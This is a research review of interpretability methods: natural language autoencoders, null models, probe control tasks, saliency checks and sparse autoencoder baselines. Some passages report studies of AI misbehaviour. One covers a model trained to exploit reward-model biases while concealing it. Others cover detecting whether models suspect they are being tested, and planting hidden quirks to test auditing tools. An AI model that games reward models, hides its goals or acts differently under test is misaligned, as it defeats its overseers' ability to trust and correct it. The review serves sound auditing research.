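Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by changing 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA one at a time, for example by replacing one name with another. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing a description made little difference, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore depends mostly on the general subject and hardly at all on individual facts.

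The true share is probably higher than 2%, because the method misses a lot. In a control where the topic was known to be in the activation, a similar test detected it only 28% of the time. Many of the specific facts also appear to be missing from the activation, since probes recovered them about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed summaries must then omit such details or invent them, and reconstruction hardly penalizes invention.

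Dingeto built small artificial tasks to test whether false claims can also help reconstruction. Every text came from a template with a few blanks, so he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls *private codes*, false wording that the reconstruction depended on, as if "mirror" had come to mean a lamp.

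He then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. Changing a coded claim had affected the original reconstructor's output in 53% to 89% of cases, but it affected the new one's in only 8% to 23%. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse, and the codes were conventions that the verbalizer and the original reconstructor shared from training together.

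There is less evidence of private codes in NLAs for real language models. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with an outside one, and the replacement was no worse than the original at telling true accounts from false ones. But for Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor read the descriptions somewhat better. Private codes may therefore contribute to false claims in some NLAs, but the evidence better supports the weak dependence on details as the explanation.

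### A word that appears everywhere

Some words turn up in descriptions whatever the activation contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the models that play a guessing game with a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer, which often named the secret word. They also counted how often each model's descriptions contained the other models' secret words.

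For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for models whose secret was a different word, and "song" was also common. Even if "book" appeared in every description for the model whose secret was "book", the likelihood ratio would be only 2.5 (1/0.40). For a secret that appeared in half of its own model's descriptions and 2% of the others, the ratio would be 25. An analyst who looked only at successful cases would count "book" and this second secret as equally good hits.

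The NLA's general tendency to name genres may explain these two words, though the study did not test this. Descriptions typically open with a label such as "Blog-style article tone", which comes from the NLA's training rather than from the model under study. In another test, a language model had to work out what fine-tuning had changed in models that gave dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. The recurring genre labels in the NLA descriptions distracted it. It scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 with these descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 when it could only question the models.

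Activation differences are unlike the activations NLAs train on, so the 40% figure may not apply to ordinary use. Most of the other secret words rarely appeared in the wrong place.

### Evidence that descriptions follow the activation

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence in favor of NLAs. They added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman, which should give something close to queen. The descriptions included the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where the third word alone never led the verbalizer to the answer. No summary by Claude had described these combined activations, so the answers must have come largely from the activations.

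Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing descriptions could change the target model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

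Adding a direction for "mouse" might make the word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment addresses this concern. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than adding a random direction did. But the underlying behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

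These experiments mainly test the reconstructor. They show that it translates English words into directions that have roughly the same meaning for the target model, which is evidence against a code as thorough as the swap of cats and dogs. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original description was right. If an analyst wrote a description of a mouse from scratch, the reconstructor might turn it into an equally effective intervention. Šekrst and Geld make a related point about the reward experiment, where the added direction may work like an extra line in the instructions without changing a belief.

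The strongest case study concerned a then-unexplained fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming answer and almost never any other.

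The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This confirmation did not depend on the NLA, and few other hypotheses would have predicted so specific an error. The near absence of other languages also rules out a general tendency to mention foreign languages, the kind of tendency that made "book" uninformative. Still, this is a single success, and its weight as evidence depends on how many other hypotheses from NLAs failed.

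A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. It had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in *reward models*, which score answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those biases without admitting it. Another language model investigated it with various tools. With an NLA, the investigator could identify the cause of the behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Some NLA descriptions named the Oxford study, although the texts used to train the NLA never mentioned it.

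This verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it too had been trained on the invented documents and could have been answering from its own knowledge. That hardly matters to an investigator who wants to find out what the model has learned, because the knowledge came from the same model either way, but it does matter for a claim about what one activation contains. Text from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, though it often mentioned particular biases. Its verbalizer began with the same knowledge, so that knowledge alone probably doesn't explain the result.

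Bazzani and Mossing tested information that a model can use but has difficulty reporting. Qwen3-8B had to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. A verbalizer that merely recovered the text would not obviously give Qwen this advantage. The verbalizer may have learned to mention clues about the author or period from its starting summaries, which a more capable Claude model wrote. But accuracy rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so the summaries can't explain all of the advantage.

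They also improved the method by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers and a weighted combination of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 steps of training, they added a reward, scored by a language model, for claims that are true of the text and its likely continuations. These changes improved most of the scores, and the reward substantially increased the share of accurate claims. When the researchers applied such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One for a list of music genres began "Music listing involving release or artist context".

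The reward makes claims about the text more reliable because someone can check them, but it does not directly train the verbalizer to describe the model's internal processing correctly. Longer training does not reliably fix this. Descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems and clues about a book's period became less useful after the first 100 steps of training, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

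### Which claims come from the activation

The general subject of a text and its last few words come mainly from the activation. They remained when the starting summaries were false, they account for most of the reconstruction score, and for single words they follow the arithmetic of the activations. Names, quotations and other details depend much more on the prior. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details.

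Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighboring tokens. True claims recurred more often than false ones. But recurrence is useful evidence only if the claim is rare elsewhere, since a common word like "book" would recur anyway.

Denamganaï measured how much an analyst can learn from this kind of reading. For each of about 95 conversations, he obtained a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A language model read the NLA's description and ranked the accounts. He calculated how much the right descriptions improved its performance over shuffled ones, as a fraction of the improvement needed for a perfect ranking. If shuffled descriptions gave 40% and the right ones 46%, the gain would be 6/60, or 10%.

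When the alternatives came from other conversations, the gains for Qwen2.5-7B were 58% to 74%, so the descriptions identified the right conversation fairly well. When the alternatives were the closely matched false accounts, the gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. A language model that read the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. An analyst can therefore learn from a description roughly what an activation is about, but can seldom use it to determine which of two similar accounts is true.

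Claims about the model's processing are harder to judge because the text can't confirm them. Denamganaï found one case where it was known whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. So if the descriptions don't mention a process, that isn't evidence that the process was absent.

The most prominent claims of this kind are about whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% were positive, which they treated as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 safety and capability tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate also moved in the expected direction when they made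 the prompts more realistic or steered the model toward or away from the idea of a test.

Something in the activations therefore differs between tests and ordinary use, and the verbalizer responds to it. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference could reflect the prompt's artificial style or benchmark format, which would produce the same results. If so, the verbalizer is responding to a difference in the activations but adding the claim that the model believes it is being tested.

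## Null models: repeating the analysis where there is nothing to find

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to follow the task. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, presented this as a warning about statistics. A typical fMRI scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If every test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels will seem active even when nothing is happening.

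Researchers can avoid this by correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so a rate of 5% for the whole brain becomes about 0.00004% for each voxel. Bennett said in Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* that the aim of the salmon study was to persuade the minority of researchers who still didn't correct for multiple comparisons to start doing so.

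*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately reproduced the error of running many tests without correcting for their number, using a copy of BERT with random weights. It correlated many summaries of the network's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, but a correction would remove them.

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help with the harder cases. A random network still computes different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", so a probe can learn to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Because that effect is real, correction won't remove it. Researchers can only find out whether they are wrongly attributing it to something the network learned by comparing the result with untrained networks.

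### Turning null scores into a p-value

The comparison can take the form of a permutation test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B null models, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe reaches an accuracy of 0.81 on the trained network, and 4 of 99 random networks score at least 0.81. Then p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. The 1 added to the top and bottom counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time.

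This reasoning holds for any number of null models, but a small number limits how strong the evidence can be. With B null models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. When the task was to predict the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. When the task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the representation of each word before the first layer and survives a pass through random layers.

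The third task used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomized everything after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above this baseline.

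That figure makes the improvement sound larger than it was, because it measures the gap relative to the variation among random networks. If their scores vary by only 0.004, a gain of 0.1 in R² amounts to 25 standard deviations. The embeddings are also trained, so the 0.45 reflects geography the model learned, and this null model tests only whether the later layers add to it.

### What to randomize

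| What the researcher randomizes | What stays the same | What a clear difference from the null suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the result |
| Some layers | The other trained layers | Training those layers contributed |
| Labels used to train the target model | Architecture and images | The result depends on what the model learned about the labels |
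| Labels given to a probe | The trained activations | The property is easier to read than an arbitrary one |
| Orientation of the activations | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular axes, such as neurons |
| Part of the analysis tool | The target model | Training that part of the tool contributed |

Randomizing the orientation means rotating all the activations together. This null can test a claim that single neurons are more meaningful than other directions. It can't test whether a property is linearly readable, because a linear probe would score the same once its weights were rotated to match. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" made a similar comparison, in which random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

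A null can also be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) tested whether networks trained to solve physics equations represented concepts that vary smoothly across space and time. Every concept easily beat a null in which its values were shuffled across the grid, because shuffling destroys the smoothness. But untrained networks also compute many smooth functions, so the study used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as its nulls, and required each concept to score above the 95th percentile of the scores from those networks.

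*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls the choice of null one of its most consequential decisions. The study searched models trained on biological data for known regulatory links between genes. Its weakest null scrambled the genes' representations. A stricter one shuffled the links only among pairs of genes with similar levels of joint activity, so that joint activity alone could not explain a positive result. In its strictest test, a finding had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null.

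### Saliency maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made weight randomization a common test in interpretability. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture, with the most important pixels highlighted. The researchers randomized the layers of image classifiers one after another, from the output down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also randomized single layers. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, and these networks memorized over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

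The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially when the weights were randomized, as they should. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back toward the image, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. An analyst who saw a crisp outline of a bird could easily conclude that the classifier had recognized the bird by its shape.

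Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after the researchers randomized many layers, but the correlation between the original and new credits fell to about zero almost immediately when signs were included. The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies the average gradient, which depends on the weights, by each pixel's difference from the reference, which does not. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the analyst keeps the signs.

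Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images influenced the test results. If a photograph contains a single centered object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and a good method should then give similar maps for both. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Its maps can therefore depend on the model, although those for ordinary photographs may not reveal this.

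The test's scoring is also flawed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score because it resembles no other map. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

Binder and colleagues also showed that partial randomization leaves much of the network's behavior intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of upper layers can use it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have connections that carry signals around a layer, and ResNet-34's outputs before and after randomizing a layer remained clearly correlated. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on a different test, which covers parts of the image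 and measures the effect on the output.

The objection about partial randomization doesn't apply when all the weights are random, so guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs still counts. That failure is a reason not to use its maps as evidence of what a network learned, but the test can't rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check. In that paper, SplitLRP ranked the pixels almost identically before and after the last three layers of an image classifier were randomized.

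To help explain such failures, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares a trained weather model's maps with those of five random models, and compares both with the input. If the trained and random maps agree because both copy the input, both will also closely resemble it. The spatial patterns in the maps had almost nothing in common with the input, which rules out copying.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe learns from labeled examples, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the activations represent. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured this by giving probes a meaningless task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb. No grammatical rule can predict these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy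 on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

The activations came from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random ones with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for the real task but helped it memorize the random labels.

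Hewitt and Liang also compared two layers of ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's word representations as input. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Activations | Accuracy, linear probe | Selectivity, linear probe | Accuracy, flexible probe | Selectivity, flexible probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
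| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but their selectivity is much higher. Probes have more difficulty recognizing individual words from this layer, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probes must rely more on properties that emerged in training. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the layer had learned nothing about grammar.

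But selectivity can also rise because a layer has lost information about which word it is processing, even if it has gained none about grammar. A random label depends only on the word, so the control task is easier for any probe when the activations identify the word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although its other tests suggested the opposite.

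A control should preserve the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing their position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

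### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap and colleagues, whose main result appeared at the beginning, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with every weight matrix, including the embeddings, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the trained embeddings left in place.
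- The model as it was before its first training step.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. The same word then looked different every time it appeared.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features and took the fuzzing test on marked words. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions scored about equally well, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. The paper also cites earlier work that found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess.

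The noise control used the same labeling model, instructions and scoring method, but did not produce good scores. The random networks' high scores must therefore depend on information those networks preserved from the text. Even with random weights, a network gives the word "papers" similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for it.

Random weights can preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + e, where z records which few concepts are present, the columns of D are their directions, and e is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + We. The same few concepts are present, but their directions have changed. Real networks do more than multiply matrices, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear networks also seemed to preserve sparse structure or even increase it. They leave open which effect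 is more important in language models.

The conclusion that an SAE has interpretable features thus comes from the prior, mainly from the corpus, whose words any network will partly preserve. A label such as "the word 'papers'" can correctly describe the random network without being evidence of anything the network learned.

The labeling model sometimes made simple features sound abstract. One feature of a random network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Its label included the phrase "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A researcher who read only the label might think the feature represented ownership or power.

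Despite their similar average scores, the trained and random models also differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Only trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity well.

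*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found another difference between trained and randomized models by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random starts. It counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On the trained model, 52% of features were stable and 10% had a match in at most 5% of the other SAEs. On a randomized GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply, although labels could still get high detection scores. The trained model's unstable features also resembled simple word detectors, with 39% of their labels mentioning parts of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

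These results suggest that a high average labeling score is poor evidence that an SAE has found learned concepts. Trained networks do contain features that random ones lack, but researchers have to compare individual features, not just averages, to find them.

### Random parts in the analysis tool

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the dictionary of directions stayed at its random starting values while the encoder learned which entries to use. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random while the dictionary and activation thresholds learned. In a third, the dictionary could learn, but each entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

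The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The third version performed almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Its labels predicted feature activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE, and its reconstructions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. It also did about as well on a causal editing test, in which changing features should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

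The fully frozen versions did considerably worse on most tests. Reconstruction fell to 58% with a random dictionary and 60% with a random encoder. They scored about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary SAE at similar settings. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had a labeling accuracy above 0.7.

The closest matches came from an SAE that was far from random. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction it learned. That is large in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, where two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The 0.8 limit therefore leaves plenty of room for learning, and the encoder had no such limit.

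The random dictionary did match the ordinary SAE on one measure. When the researchers picked the single feature from each that best predicted a property, such as a person's profession, both features reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary inflates this score, because some of its tens of thousands of features will match any concept by chance. The salmon analysis had a similar problem, because it also searched a huge number of candidates for a match.

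Tests on artificial data with 3,200 known features gave more direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering most of the true features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

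Randomizing the tool and randomizing the target model test different things. A good score with a random dictionary shows that such a score is weak evidence that a dictionary's individual directions are ones the network uses. It doesn't suggest that the network lacks meaningful structure, because the activations still came from a trained network. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

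### Failures that a null model can and cannot detect

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which a finding can fail:

1. *Estimation error*. The result depends on a particular seed, dataset or setting, or on a missing correction for multiple comparisons, as with the salmon.
2. *Misspecification*. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. An example would be a single straight-line boundary for a concept that lies in the middle of a range.
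3. *Non-identifiability*. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. *A mismatch between measurement and claim*. A researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, for example, but reports that the network computes sentiment.

Ordinary statistical methods address estimation error, and null models address much of the gap between what was measured and what is claimed. If a probe is as accurate on random networks as on the trained one, its accuracy can't be evidence of a learned computation. Higher accuracy on the trained network still isn't evidence that the network uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention.

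The paper proposes that researchers report their findings in a way that exposes all four problems. They should state which behavior and inputs they are explaining, which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which forms of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should report how much error remains with the best explanation and whether other explanations fit the evidence equally well. They should also give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices, and compare their results with named null models. Finally, they should say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

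It argues that null models need not take much compute, because a researcher can rotate activations or shuffle a probe's labels without retraining the target model. They take more when each null needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each of theirs, so 99 such nulls would take nearly 1,200 hours. Heap and colleagues repeated their measurements with five seeds only for the smallest model. Five null models can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, so these comparisons can reveal large similarities but can't establish that a small difference is significant.

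More null models would not solve non-identifiability, because the test compares an explanation with chance results, not with rival explanations. If a researcher scored each of the 45,500 perfect explanations of the small XOR network by its fit and tested it against the same null models, all of them would get the same p-value, however small. The test can reject an explanation that a random network would support equally well, as happened with flexible maps in causal abstraction. To choose among the explanations that pass, the researcher needs evidence that fits some of them better than others.

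## Designs that vary the model and the prior together

Suppose a labeling pipeline labels 70% of a vision network's features "animal", and 55% of the features in a null model with random weights. Training seems to account for the difference of 15 percentage points, but the gap might disappear with a different labeling model. If the researcher instead keeps the trained network and changes the labeling model, the share may fall to 40%. This shows that the label depends on the labeling model, but not whether the network contributed to either figure. Running each labeling model on both networks shows whether the network affects the share and whether that effect depends on the labeling model.

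### A two-by-two design

In this invented example, prior A is a labeling model trained on captions that name objects, and prior B is one trained on captions that also describe textures. Both label 200 features from the trained network and 200 from the null model, using the same photographs and instructions. The table shows the share labeled "animal".

| Network | Prior A | Prior B | Difference between priors |
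|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Null | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Difference between networks | 0.15 | 0.15 | |

The *model effect* is the average difference between the networks, 0.15. The *prior effect* is the average difference between the priors, 0.30. The *interaction* is the amount by which the model effect changes with the prior:

(0.70 − 0.55) − (0.40 − 0.25) = 0

The original 0.70 therefore consists of 0.15 from the model, 0.30 from the prior and 0.25 that remains after the researcher replaces both. That remainder may come from something all four analyses share, such as a photo collection full of animals.

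If the trained network scored 0.25 with prior B instead of 0.40, training would add 0.15 with prior A and nothing with prior B. The interaction would be 0.15, and the average model effect of 0.075 would not match the effect under either prior. Labeling with prior A might detect real animal features that labeling with prior B misses. Alternatively, training might only have made each feature's examples more alike, and labeling with prior A might produce "animal" whenever the examples look alike. The table is consistent with both explanations, so the researcher would have to test both labeling models on features whose meaning is already known.

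Interactions are also hard to measure. If the four sets of labels are independent, 200 features per cell give a 95% margin of error of about 0.065 for the model and prior effects and 0.13 for the interaction. Even if the estimated interaction is zero, the true interaction could be 0.10. Halving these margins takes four times as many features. The researcher also needs several null models, as in a permutation test.

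The sizes of the effects depend on which alternative prior and model the researcher chooses. If prior B resembled prior A and gave 0.65 and 0.50, the prior effect would shrink to 0.05 while the model effect stayed at 0.15. The prior would then seem to matter a third as much as the model, instead of twice as much. A null model that kept some trained layers could also shrink the model effect. The variance decomposition of SAE scores had this limitation too. A researcher should therefore publish all four numbers and name the alternatives, since a single percentage would not show them.

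Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design in *Would this change your answer?* to test whether language models have special access to their own internal states. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each model learned to predict both itself and the other, using the same data about each target. If one model were the better predictor overall, it would do better on both targets. Special access would appear as an interaction, with each model having an advantage at predicting itself. They found no such advantage, although other researchers had found one with the same two models on a narrower task.

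### A different prior that can still do the job

If prior B were a poor labeling model that wrote "object" for almost everything, the share labeled "animal" would fall to nearly zero for both networks. The table would show a large prior effect, and an analyst might mistake prior B's inability to recognize animal features for their absence from the network. A useful counterfactual prior must differ from the original in the suspected bias but do about as well on cases with known answers.

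*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) provides such cases for language models that explain circuits. Its benchmark has 84 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 163 components whose roles are known. The language model examines a component, proposes a role, writes code to test it with interventions, and revises the proposal if the test refutes it. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

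| Language model | Role category | Role description | Description of whole task | Share of code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Claude and Gemini describe roles about equally well, so if they disagreed about a new circuit, it would be reasonable to suspect that their priors differ. If Qwen disagreed with them, it would more likely have failed at the task. Qwen's weakness is largely invisible in the score for role categories, because there are only five categories and always choosing the most common one would score 0.44 (72 of 163). GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, so its disagreements might come from programming errors.

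The test of competence also has to measure the right skill. For example, reconstruction scores were nearly the same for the ordinary natural language autoencoder and the one that started from false summaries.

### Models with a known mechanism

Khan and colleagues know the components' roles because the networks began as programs. A compiler called Tracr turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so each component carries out a step of that program. Compiled weights don't look like those that ordinary training produces. InterpBench, the collection behind the benchmark, therefore uses new networks trained to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled ones do, with a penalty for contributions from any other component.

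*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to make 30 more such networks with this training, but only eight were usable. Another 21 did not reproduce their program's behavior on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. Even a network that matches its program's behavior may use a different algorithm, so the training also uses interventions.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to train networks that behave the same but use different mechanisms. The researchers find several programs that solve the same task, then train networks of different sizes to implement each one. If an analysis returns the same explanation for two different mechanisms, that explanation must come from the behavior or the analyst's prior. Random networks can't provide this test because they lack the behavior as well as the mechanism.

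Newly written programs also make it harder for a language model to answer from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 investigate circuits from six published analyses, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But for one circuit, which completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, Claude could also list the components and their roles without doing any experiments.

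To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed shuffled results into its experimental data, a graded form of signal ablation. Its accuracy on this circuit changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. Claude was therefore using the data, but its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could come from either memory or an ability to recognize the real pattern. Khan and colleagues left this task out of their benchmark because a language model might remember the answer.

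Nobody can yet write a large language model as a program, so researchers plant behaviors in existing models through further training, as they did with PersonaQA and the secret-word models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers plant a behavior affects how easily interpretability tools find it. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models with seven methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

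They also made 96 *distilled* models, each of which learned a quirk only from another model's outputs. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models distilled from them. The rate was only 5.6% when the original model had learned its quirk from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although they checked this for only one quirk.

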